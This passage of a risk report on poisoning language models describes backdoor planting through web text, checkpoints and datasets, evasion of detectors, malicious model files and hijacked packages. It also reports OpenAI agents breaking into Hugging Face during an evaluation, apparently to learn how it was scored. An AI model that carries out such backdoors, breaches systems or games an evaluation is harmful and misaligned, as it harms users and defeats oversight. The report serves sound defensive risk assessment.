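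The form of the poison affects how strong the result is, but probably not its direction. Graf and colleagues wrote their poison as questions and answers, which is closer to the transcripts that worked poorly for Hu and colleagues. Yet even with transcripts, the success rate for the natural trigger was highest in the largest agent. When Graf and colleagues removed the speaker labels to make the poison look more natural, the largest model kept none of the preference after fine-tuning. This is consistent with the finding that prose works better for agents, because the unlabelled text was still a question and an answer, not a document explaining a fact.

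The two studies also overlap less in model size than they seem to. Most of Graf and colleagues' decline happened below 709 million parameters, and the smallest agent in the other study had 600 million. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the remaining preference rose slightly at all three poison rates. A change of a point or two could easily be noise with 20 test questions for each of three pairs of companies, but the studies don't strongly conflict in the size range they both cover.

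The rise with model size in the agent study is less regular than it appears from the averages. With the rare string, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 4.0% here, but 20.8% in the separate run with a tenth as many poisoned documents and 40 billion tokens of text. Chance differences between training runs, or the amount of clean text, can evidently matter more than a tenfold change in the number of poisoned documents.

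No study seems to have made a clean comparison by planting both a triggered action and a general preference in the same models, using the same style of document and the same post-training. Until one does, risk assessors shouldn't assume that post-training or a larger model will remove a triggered backdoor. They can expect fine-tuning to weaken a general preference somewhat, though the chatbot study is a reason not to expect much. Both judgements extend results from models of at most 7 billion parameters to products that may be far larger.

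### Poison that never contains the behaviour

In the attacks so far, the poisoned text shows or describes the behaviour, so a developer who learns of a backdoor can search the training data for its source. *Winter Soldier* describes a method, indirect poisoning, that prevents such a search. Models learned to follow a secret prompt with a secret response, although neither appeared anywhere in the training data. The purpose was defensive, to let someone who publishes a dataset use the secret to prove that a company had trained on it.

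The method works because each training example moves the model's parameters in some direction. The researchers calculated how training on the secret would move the parameters, then used optimisation to find other texts that would move them the same way. Models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters learned the secret when these texts made up 0.003% of their training tokens.

To test whether the behaviour survived, the team trained poisoned models on a further billion clean tokens. They then measured what share of the five tokens in the response ranked among the model's 20 most likely next tokens. About one token in 2,500 would rank that high by chance. The share was 20% in the smallest model, 80% in the middle one and 100% in the largest, the same as without the extra training.

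This is weaker evidence of persistence than it looks. The clean tokens came from the same kind of text as the pretraining data, so the test resembled a longer pretraining run more than the post-training that turns a model into an assistant, which the researchers leave to future work. Being among the 20 most likely guesses is also a much lower bar than producing the response. It is enough to prove where the data came from, but an attacker usually needs the model to carry out the planted behaviour.

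Indirect poisoning would also require more from an attacker. The researchers needed a trained model similar to the target to craft the texts, and they generally assumed they knew how the target splits text into tokens. When the target split text differently, the share for a 360-million-parameter model was 59%, so the attack can still work after a wrong guess. In a feasibility rating, this technique would score more points for expertise and equipment than writing plausible web pages would, and standard quality filters can still catch the strange texts it produces. For now, it mainly shows that a search of the training data for a trigger could find nothing even though the model has a backdoor.

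### Finding a backdoor before release

Since ordinary tests miss these backdoors, a developer has to look for them specifically. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent trial of detection methods, gave mixed results. The trial used about 800 backdoored models, built for the purpose, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. It assumed a defender who has the model's parameters and knows what kind of misbehaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison.

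The best-performing method was a brute-force search. The researchers added each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

Those figures overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had put the true trigger on the list of candidates. A defender who suspects a single-token trigger can also make sure it is on the list by testing the whole vocabulary, which takes several million responses. Testing every two-token trigger drawn from the same list would involve 576 million candidates and some 86 billion responses. The search is also of little use against a trigger that consists of a topic or a situation.

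False alarms were also a problem. In one model, half of the random tokens unlocked harmful answers at least 53% of the time, and in another, 97% of them changed a safety label from unsafe to safe. The true trigger's high rank is uninformative in such a model, although a developer would have good reason not to release the model anyway. An additional measurement, of how strongly each candidate suppresses the model's internal mechanism for a behaviour such as refusal, removed most of the false candidates and kept nearly all the real triggers.

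Methods that work backwards from the bad behaviour to an input did worse. They never recovered the planted trigger and instead found strings that would break many models' safety training. Scores on standard benchmarks changed by only a few points, except on one test of truthfulness, where they changed by up to 10%. The researchers suggest using this shift as a warning sign, but they measured it against a matched clean model, which the defender in their scenario doesn't have.

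The Trigger in the Haystack scanner takes a different approach, which relies on models memorising some of their training data. It tries to get a model to reproduce the poisoned data it was trained on, then looks for suspicious strings that recur. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models trained to write insecure code. The clean sample is small, so a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

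The scanner also depends on traces of the poison appearing in the text the model generates. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model with a planted obsession, and only one of 512 freely generated texts related to the obsession. The paper's method, which compares the suspect model with another model, made that one text stand out. A developer who has fine-tuned a model may well have an earlier version to compare it with, but one who pretrained a model on poisoned data from the start probably has no clean version.

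It may even be possible to find a trigger without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a method that uses only the model's parameters and often ranks one of the trigger's tokens first in a vocabulary of 49,152 or more. The researchers also showed that an attacker who knows about the method can defeat it during training without weakening the backdoor. Doing so requires control of the training, which the supplier of a tampered checkpoint has. A method like this might therefore work better against someone who can only plant text on the web.

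Most of this evidence comes from backdoors added by fine-tuning, so it is poorly suited to judging web poisoning, which would plant them during pretraining. Hughes and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into finished models, mostly with 10% of the examples poisoned, and the method that reads triggers from parameters was also built for fine-tuned models. Backdoors from pretraining may look different inside the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined the Gaperon models, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining for others to study. It suggests that these triggers work through the model's normal mechanisms for handling languages. If so, a detector that looks for unusual internal activity could miss them.

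The planted behaviour itself can also be hard to find inside the model. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studied a trigger that makes a model change language. Simple classifiers applied to the model's internal state still identified the text as English through the middle and later layers, even though the model was about to switch.

Even without finding the trigger, developers can try to detect when it takes effect. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes classifiers that used a model's internal activity to distinguish imminent misbehaviour from normal operation almost perfectly in models that researchers had deliberately backdoored. These classifiers may not work on a different family of models, or against an attacker who has trained the backdoor to evade them.

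Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions. Whatever the trigger looks like, the agent eventually has to run a command, and a developer can confine the agent to an isolated environment, limit its permissions or ask a person to approve risky steps. These controls don't change the poisoned model, but they add a barrier between the backdoor and the harm. An attack should therefore be rated more feasible against a product that runs an agent's commands unchecked than against one that uses the same model with these controls.

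## Compromised models, datasets and software from public repositories

Someone who plants text on the web has to get it past a developer's filters and then hope that it survives post-training. An attacker who publishes a finished model avoids both problems by doing the training themselves. They can check that the backdoor works before anyone downloads the model, but they have to get people to use it.

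Developers download models and datasets from public repositories such as Hugging Face, and software from repositories such as PyPI, which hosts Python packages. Attackers can hide malicious code in a model file, build a backdoor into a model's parameters, or poison a dataset that others use for post-training. They can also take over an account, project name or software package that people already trust, and use it to deliver any of these. Attackers have repeatedly used malicious model files and hijacked packages, but most of the evidence on backdoored models and poisoned post-training data comes from experiments.

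Companies were poorly prepared for such attacks at first. *Understanding the Security Implications of the Machine-Learning Supply Chain* (Herpig, 2020) cites a survey in which 25 of 28 organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

### Model files that run code

A checkpoint consists mostly of numbers, but some file formats, such as pickle, Python's built-in format for saving data, can also contain instructions. Python follows these instructions to rebuild the saved objects when it loads a pickle file, and they can start other programs. A malicious file therefore runs the attacker's code as soon as someone loads it, with that person's permissions, even if the model works normally.

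The attacker needs a free account on a public repository and a file that people want to load. One upload can reach many people. If one of them develops models, the attacker's code may be able to change the training data or parameters on their machine, so a malicious file can also be the first step in a poisoning attack.

Real attackers have distributed malicious files through public repositories. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) reports that investigators have found many malicious repositories on Hugging Face that used pickle files for phishing. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites nullifAI, another case on the same platform.

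The main remedy is a file format that can't contain instructions. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed, holds only the parameters and a description of how they are arranged. *DITTO* (2026) examined about 10,000 popular, recently created repositories on Hugging Face and found pickle files in 929 of them, or 9.3%. Most popular new models apparently no longer need pickle. Obscure uploads may be different, and they probably include most of the malicious files.

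Those 929 repositories held 9,544 pickle files. Hugging Face's scanner had labelled 5,840 of them "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe", and the other 685 had no valid scan result. The files labelled "unsafe" aren't necessarily malicious. The "caution" labels may be the bigger problem, because users who see a warning on nearly a third of files will probably learn to ignore it.

The scanner works from lists of permitted and forbidden operations, which *The Art of Hide and Seek* describes as inherently incomplete. A safe format gives stronger protection because the file can't store executable code, but it doesn't help if the repository also contains ordinary program code that the user agrees to run.

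### Checkpoints with a backdoor in the parameters

A checkpoint in a safe format can still have a backdoor, and can pass a file scanner, because the backdoor is in the parameters. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that safe formats and file scanners deal only with code that runs when the file loads.

To publish a backdoored model, an attacker needs an open model to start from, the computing power to modify it, and an account to upload the result. The backdoor reaches everyone who downloads that version, and it may spread further because people merge published models and upload the results. A company that trains the model on its own data may not remove the backdoor. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models persisted after others had adapted the models.

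*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft and Northeastern University, tested this route on coding agents. A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the program that passes files to the model and runs the commands it generates. In the paper's scenario, an attacker trains a backdoor into an open model and publishes it as an improved version. After that, the attacker can't choose who downloads the model or which harness they use.

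The researchers used two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, which people can run on their own computers. They trained each one on poisoned examples and successful solutions to about 2,400 coding tasks. Each backdoor made the agent do one of three things when it read the trigger: delete the user's working files, leak the commands the user typed, or open the computer to remote control. The researchers then ran the agents on five open-source projects that weren't in the training data.

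With one poisoned example for every two clean solutions, the attack succeeded between 84.1% and 94.8% of the time, depending on the model and the action. With one for every four, it succeeded between 32.7% and 63.4% of the time. On tasks resembling the training data, it succeeded at least 85.9% of the time at either poison rate, so a test on familiar tasks would have hidden most of the difference. The agent misbehaved without the trigger in only one of the 12 combinations of model, action and poison rate, where it did so in 5% of tests.

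The researchers also added a matching clean example for each poisoned one, so the poison made up a quarter of the training set at the higher rate and a sixth at the lower. Nobody could reach such large shares by planting text on the web. But the publisher of a checkpoint chooses the whole training set and has no reason to limit the poison, so the small numbers of poisoned examples used in earlier experiments matter much less for this route.

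#### Hiding the damage

The backdoor training also made the models worse at ordinary programming, which could discourage people from using them. To restore this ability, the researchers gave the models a short round of reinforcement learning on 100 to 200 ordinary coding tasks. The table shows the results for the command-leaking backdoor, with average scores on two benchmarks of programming and command-line work.

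| Model | Stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | Original | 31.0% | 42.9% | – |
| | With backdoor | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| 9 billion parameters | Original | 40.9% | 54.3% | – |
| | With backdoor | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| | After reinforcement learning | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

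The smaller model outperformed the original on one benchmark and did slightly worse on the other, so an attacker could truthfully advertise the improvement. The larger model hardly recovered and stayed 4.4 and 7.0 points below the original. Syros and colleagues describe its recovery more favourably because they also report scores that exclude tasks on which the agent ran out of time. On that measure, the larger model beat the original on the first benchmark and came within 1.3 points of it on the second, but a user would notice an agent that keeps running out of time.

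The comparison also favors the backdoored models, because the originals didn't get the extra reinforcement learning and might have improved as much or more with it. This doesn't matter much to an attacker, who only needs the published model to look attractive next to the one people already have.

The researchers conclude that ordinary post-training is not an effective defence against backdoors. Their evidence is limited, because the reinforcement learning lasted at most 22 steps and was meant to restore the model's abilities. A company that trained the model for much longer on its own data might weaken the backdoor more. The agent experiments in the previous section are better evidence that the backdoor would often survive, because backdoors in those experiments persisted through three stages of clean post-training.

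#### What the attacker would need

The equipment was modest. Training the backdoor into either model needed only one NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor that anyone can rent. The reinforcement learning used four processors, which were a newer type for the larger model. Skill was a bigger barrier than equipment, because the researchers found that a few poisoned examples weren't enough and had to build a two-stage training process. They expect this barrier to fall as tools for training agents improve.

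The attacker also can't be sure that the backdoor will work in the victim's harness. The researchers wrote the poisoned examples in the format of Anthropic's Claude Code. In Claude Code, the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter models carried out the attack in 97.0% and 91.0% of tests. The rates fell to 74.0% and 77.0% in Pi, an open-source harness, and to 37.3% and 63.0% in OpenAI's Codex. These rates are still high, given that the poisoned training included no examples from either harness.

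In another version, the researchers limited the backdoor to Claude Code. It worked there in 62.8% of tests on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one, and never in Pi. A company that tests a downloaded model in one harness and deploys it in another could therefore miss the backdoor.

All these rates assume that the agent has read the trigger, which the researchers themselves placed in the project's files. A real attacker would still have to get the trigger into something the victim's agent reads.

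Defenders might catch this attack by monitoring the agent's reasoning. The backdoored models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning, and models trained without this step almost never carried out the attack on unfamiliar projects. But three members of the team had already helped to poison a model so that it produced an attacker's chosen output while its reasoning looked harmless.

#### Cheaper methods

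Simpler backdoors take less work. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, by the security company AISLE, describes planting the same harmless test behaviour in five open models with one small round of fine-tuning each. The models repaired security flaws correctly but added a line when the code belonged to one particular project. The trigger was the project itself, so a search for suspicious words would have found nothing.

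An attacker may not need to train a model to compromise it. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units that make up a network, can plant a backdoor in a capable agent. The technique, called Lazarus, requires no retraining, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The same research found that frontier AI agents could spot the edits as anomalies in the parameters. This check may be less useful against a backdoor created by training, which usually makes smaller changes to far more parameters.

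*Model-as-a-Trojan* is too pessimistic in arguing that nothing can distinguish a backdoor from the model's other abilities until the trigger appears. Besides this method of finding edits, developers can use Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner from the previous section, which AI News describes as a way to audit a model before it goes into production. But these methods have been tried on backdoors that researchers made, and a clean result can't establish that a model is safe.

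#### Whether anyone has done it

These experiments show that a backdoored checkpoint can work, but not that attackers have published one. Syros and colleagues kept their models off public repositories, so they didn't test how many people would download them. Kobie (2026) reports in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'* that Microsoft said it hadn't seen anyone use the neuron-editing technique in a real attack.

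The lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have occurred. AI policy writer Banerjee notes that the most successful sabotage is the kind nobody hears about. This applies especially to backdoored checkpoints. Investigators can find and examine the code in a malicious pickle file, but a backdoored model behaves normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. Until recently, hardly anyone had a practical way to look for one.

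### Poisoned post-training datasets

Microsoft's warning covers datasets as well as models. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), an article for security teams, treats both as ways for an attacker to run code on a victim's machine. The article shares three authors with the coding-agent study.

Many developers fine-tune models on datasets that other people have published. An attacker can publish such a dataset or contribute to an existing one without access to the developer's computers. A single poisoned dataset can affect every developer who trains on it, and their users. However, the attacker has less control than one who publishes a compromised checkpoint, because each developer chooses the model and the training settings, so a backdoor may work in one resulting model and fail in another.

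*Malice in Agentland* (2025) tested the attack on training data for web agents, which consisted of step-by-step records, called traces, of an agent completing tasks. Poisoning 100 traces, or 2.5% of the dataset, produced an attack success rate of 97.13%. None of the four guardrail models tested, which developers use to screen text for harmful content, reliably detected the poisoned data.

Earlier, Pallakonda and colleagues found that it took at least 750 poisoned examples to teach an agent a hidden action reliably. The two studies used different tasks and training data, and a whole trace may teach a model more than a shorter example. Treating either number as a minimum in a risk assessment would be unwise.

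The attacker may not have to touch the dataset. *Malice in Agentland* also considered someone who tampers with the environment in which a developer records the traces, so that the developer unknowingly produces poisoned data. Checking the dataset's origin would then lead back to the developer's own staff. ServiceNow's *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a summary of the study by its research team, notes more generally that developers can inspect code but often treat large datasets and pretrained models as black boxes.

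#### Poison without a trigger

A poisoned dataset can also change how a model performs one kind of task without a trigger. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) tried to make models mention a chosen year, animal, place or person whenever they wrote a poem or story. They fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones.

The researchers tried 16 versions of the attack on each of 12 models. With the most successful version for each model, 11 of the 12 included the chosen content in more than 70% of their poems. The average over all versions was 38.8%. An attacker who can't test on the target model should expect a result closer to the average, although they could test on another copy if the developer uses a public model. The design of the poisoned examples mattered more than model size, which had no consistent effect.

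On unrelated tasks, the models mentioned the chosen content in an average of only 0.47% of answers, and their scores on three standard benchmarks changed by an average of one percentage point. A developer who relied on such benchmarks would have no reason to suspect the dataset.

Inserting a country into a poem does little harm, but a supplier could use the same method to promote a product in every summary a model writes. The experiments don't show how well that would work, because the researchers chose creative tasks where extra details fit naturally. The success rate also fell from 34% for 100-word texts to 12% for 1,000-word texts. The researchers made six passes over the training data so the poison could take full effect, and the effect might be weaker for a developer who makes fewer.

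Training models to predict the instructions in each example, as well as the answer, may be an easy partial defence for developers. Sun and colleagues normally trained the models to predict only the answer, and the attack succeeded much less often when they trained them to predict both. This was a side experiment, and nobody seems to have tested the change against attackers who adapt to it.

Neither study is evidence that anyone has poisoned a public post-training dataset, since the researchers poisoned their own copies.

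### Hijacked accounts, names and packages

An attacker who takes over software that people already use doesn't have to persuade them to try something new. The attacker needs a stolen password or publishing credential, a weakness in the repository, or a name its owner has given up. A single compromise reaches everyone who installs or updates the software before somebody notices.

This route has the strongest record of real attacks. On 29 October 2026, someone replaced the Claude Code extension in the marketplace of Cursor, a code editor, with a tampered version. It was available for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). Anthropic's own channels still supplied clean versions. CodeReport Global's *Claude Code 2.1.313 Backdoor* (2026) cites an estimate by the security company Sophos that the attack may have affected up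 to 5,000 users.

The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026) describes how the extension gave the attacker lasting remote access to the computer and sent out details about it. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) also analysed the attack. Hall's *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise* (2026) points out that an extension runs with the permissions of the editor and its user, so it could immediately read the user's files and source code. This kind of backdoor is ordinary malicious software, and the Claude model was unchanged.

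Less than three weeks later, *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reported two malicious releases of a Microsoft package for building AI agents. They stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and for GitHub Actions, a service that automatically builds and publishes software. The malicious code ran whenever Python started, so it could steal credentials from developers who had installed the package but never used it.

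Stolen credentials can spread an attack from one project to the next. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes Miasma, a self-spreading program developed from a September 2025 worm. In June 2026 its operators used hijacked publishing credentials to place malicious code in more than 90 versions of 32 Red Hat packages. Those packages weren't AI software, but Miasma later attacked Microsoft's code repositories, where it used AI programming tools to run its code.

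The attackers in these three cases reportedly sought access and credentials, and none of the cases is known to have involved model poisoning. But they show that attackers can reach the machines and accounts of people who build AI systems. An outsider with those credentials might be able to change a dataset or replace a checkpoint, and so would have nearly the same access as an insider.

#### Abandoned names

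An attacker may be able to take over a project name without breaking into anything. When a publisher deletes an account, someone else may be able to register the same name, much as with an expired web domain. Software that looks up a model by its publisher and project name will then fetch the new owner's file.

In 2025, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, uploaded its own files under abandoned names on Hugging Face and got code to run in model-hosting services at Google and Microsoft. The researchers attacked only deployments they had set up themselves, so the demonstration shows that the route worked but not that criminals had used it.

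#### The break-in at Hugging Face

An attacker who broke into the repository itself could in principle change models from many publishers at once. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR (August 2026), in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration", found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. They wouldn't have needed to alter a hosted model to do that, but their motive alone doesn't prove that they left every model unchanged.

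### What the controls check

Each common control answers a narrow question about a file, and none of them answers whether the model inside will behave safely.

| Control | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe file format | Code hidden in a parameter file | Backdoors in the parameters, and program code supplied alongside them |
| File scanner | Files with known dangerous instructions | Instructions missing from its lists, and all behavioural backdoors |
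| Digital signature | Files that someone changed after the publisher signed them | A dishonest publisher, or a thief with the publisher's credentials |
| Pinned version | Malicious updates, and new files under a reused name | Versions that were malicious from the start |
| Provenance record | Models or data from sources the user doesn't accept | Poison inside an accepted source, and false entries in the record |

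A digital signature lets a user check who approved a file and whether it has changed since. Hugging Face supports signatures for models, but few people use them, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, and platforms have no common method for checking a model's integrity. Universal signing wouldn't have exposed Miasma's packages, because its operators published them through the hijacked accounts, which gave the packages valid signed records of how they had been built.

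Pinning means accepting only one exact version of a file. It works best when the user records the file's cryptographic hash, because whoever takes over a project can reuse its name and version number but can't easily produce a different file with the same hash. The software also has to check that the file matches. In September 2026, researchers at AIR Security disclosed that four major coding agents, from Anthropic, OpenAI, GitHub and Google, didn't verify that the plug-in code they had fetched matched the pinned version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that this flaw could let an attacker run code without any action by the user. The disclosure isn't evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

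Ordinary text in a download may be dangerous to an agent. People share "skills", which are sets of instructions that teach an agent a task, and some agents install them automatically. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that one malicious skill in a shared collection can reach every agent that installs skills from it automatically. A hash check would not detect the malicious skill, because it would only confirm that each agent had received the same instructions.

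Provenance records list where a model came from and which data and software went into it. They help developers avoid unknown suppliers and find affected products after someone discovers a compromise. *Agents of Chaos* cautions that neither these records nor signatures and hashes establish that a model behaves safely. An accurate record may list a dataset that nobody has yet recognised as poisoned.

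Waiting before installing an update is another simple defence. Anyone who waited a day would have avoided the tampered Claude Code extension, which was available for only 11 hours. But waiting also delays security fixes, and it offers little protection against a backdoored checkpoint, which could remain in a public repository for years before anyone finds the trigger.

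## Recorded attempts to poison training data

Known attempts to change a model through its training data are much rarer than malicious model files and hijacked software packages. As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone planting a backdoor in a commercial language model through its pretraining data. Several groups have openly filled websites with false, faulty or one-sided text to try to influence AI. Most evidence that this works comes from chatbots that search the web, rather than from models trained on the text.

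### Two early cases

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot designed to learn from its conversations on Twitter. Users organised to send it racist and abusive messages. Within a day it was posting similar ones, and Microsoft took it offline. The attackers needed only free accounts and a few hours. Tay isn't a clear example of poisoning, though, because some of its worst posts were sentences that users had asked it to repeat.

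The second case involved VirusTotal, a service where anyone can upload suspicious files. Security companies use the uploads to improve their malware detectors. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee investigated an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to ATLAS, the non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, someone had used a code-rewriting program to turn one sample into many variants and uploaded them within a short time. Most of the variants wouldn't run, but several companies' products began to classify them as that ransomware. Nobody identified the uploader, and nobody seems to have published how much worse any detector became.

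Both systems constantly took in new material from the public, so an attacker could see results quickly and adjust. By contrast, someone who plants text for a language model's pretraining may have to wait a year to find out whether it had any effect.

### Text learned in training and text found by web search

Many chatbots use retrieval, which means they search the web before they answer and add the pages they find to the model's prompt. The model can then repeat a false claim that was never in its training data. For this to work, the attacker's claim has to be available when the chatbot searches, rather than when the training data is collected.

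| | Retrieved while answering | Learned in training |
|---|---|---|
| When the page must be online | When the user asks | When the crawler visits |
| Time until any effect | Hours or days | Months or years |
| If the page later disappears | The effect soon ends | The copy in the dataset remains |
| Typical evidence | The answer cites the page | The claim appears with web search switched off |
| Remedy | Exclude the page from search | Retrain the model or filter its answers |

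News reports often use "poisoning" for both tampering with training data and planting web pages that chatbots find by searching. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. No developer trains and releases a model that fast, so the chatbots must have found the page by searching, although the post's title refers to training data.

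Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) suggests that whatever a chatbot ingests becomes training data. That can happen if a developer later crawls the same page, but the page would still have to pass filtering.

### Poison Fountain and r/poisonai

Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, is a campaign to damage AI models in general. *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) describes how the campaign gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead AI crawlers to a practically endless supply of faulty code. The organisers are anonymous, and one says that members work for major US AI companies. A site owner needs no skill and spends almost nothing, because the organisers generate the text.

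Nobody seems to have measured how many sites take part in Poison Fountain, or whether it has made any commercial model worse. The earlier filtering tests suggest that much of its material could reach a training set. According to The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them*, the campaign was inspired by a finding from Anthropic and others that a few hundred documents can be enough to poison a model. But that finding concerned a triggered backdoor, and the campaign aims to damage models generally. General damage probably requires poison in proportion to the size of the dataset, so Poison Fountain would need a great many sites.

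The Reddit community r/poisonai also began in January and had about 46,000 followers by August. Its members post absurd falsehoods in the style of news, and anyone with a free Reddit account can take part. Members spread a false story that Donald Trump and JD Vance had died of rabies, and in June 2026 DuckDuckGo's AI search feature presented it to users as fact.

AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo's model "absorbed" the false story of Trump's death. The OECD incident monitor's AI-generated summary, *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), attributes the error to "poisoned training or input data". The details suggest that the model retrieved the story rather than learning it in training. The Reddit posts dated Trump's death to 7 June, and the false answer was in the news by 25 June. AI Incident Database's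 *Incident 1644* (2026) records that the answer cited a false article on a site called WKNA49, which had repeated the story. DuckDuckGo said that someone had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and fixed the result.

This one wrong answer from one product doesn't show that the community has changed any model's parameters. Its posts remain online, so they may still end up in training data. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against r/poisonai because it considered the content clearly satire.

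### Political campaigns

Governments and their contractors have more money and patience than Reddit users. The best-known case of poisoning at this level is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* cites investigations that found more than 190 sites and 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. Investigators concluded that the articles were meant mainly for AI training data rather than human readers. The operators can publish as much as they like because they own the sites, but their costs are unknown.

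An audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks disinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. Auditors chose questions about those claims, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower. The audit also didn't separate claims the chatbots learned in training from claims they found through web search. Brandizzi found some of the network's pages in NVIDIA's Nemotron training data, but nobody has shown how much those pages changed a model's answers.

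#### Israel's contractors

Two campaigns for the Israeli government are unusually well documented because US law requires agents of foreign governments to disclose their work. In August 2026 a website called the Hanover Institute for Public Policy began publishing long reports, mostly under titles phrased like questions to a chatbot. The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026) counted 124 reports and more than 560,000 words in nine days. *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (Porath, 2026) traces the site to Piro, a New York company working for Israel's government advertising agency through the advertising group Havas. Invoices in the disclosure filings total $1 million, according to 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, but they also cover audience research, scriptwriting and distribution.

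CTech reports that Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the site's articles, and correctly notes that citing articles isn't the same as retraining a model. The site would also be a very small source of training data, with 560,000 words, or roughly 750,000 tokens. If a developer added them to a dataset the size of Olmo 3's, the poison rate would be about one-eightieth of the lowest rate that Graf and colleagues tested for planting preferences.

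Clock Tower X, the firm of Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, runs the other campaign. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) describes nine websites and reports that Israel had paid the firm $9 million by April 2026, though the firm also runs text-message and advertising campaigns. Parscale's team said that popular AI systems were using the sites, but declined to publish data. Axios ran one ChatGPT search using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of the nine.

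Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) states that the campaign is working, citing experts who reviewed its analysis of chatbot queries and training data. In one example, Perplexity listed a Clock Tower X site as its top source when answering a question about US military cooperation with Israel, which is evidence of retrieval rather than training. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) goes further, saying that Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini had been "successfully trained" on the sites. Citations can't establish that a model was trained on them. Even if the sites were found in a training set, showing that they had changed an answer would require a comparison with a similar model trained without them.

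Drop Site also mentions the 250-document result, but that result concerned a rare trigger, not a subject already covered by an enormous amount of competing text on the web.

#### State media that nobody aimed at AI

The best evidence that political text changes models through training comes from ordinary state media. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected about 730,000 Chinese news articles that the state had scripted or selected. In the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, they found 3.1 million documents (1.64%) that shared long passages with those articles, about 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3% to 24%.

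Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news domains. Other sites had copied the rest, so a developer who blocked the known domains would have missed most of the documents.

Commercial models had probably learned from this material too. When given the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media, they completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. To test the effect on answers, the researchers continued pretraining Meta's Llama 2 13B on scripted articles and then post-trained it in English. After 6,400 articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but less strongly. The model had seen little Chinese before this concentrated training, so the effect on a commercial model may be a different size.

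Waight and colleagues believe the influence on commercial models has so far been "indirect and unintentional", so it doesn't count as a poisoning attack. For a feasibility rating, it mainly shows what a government could do through access it already has.

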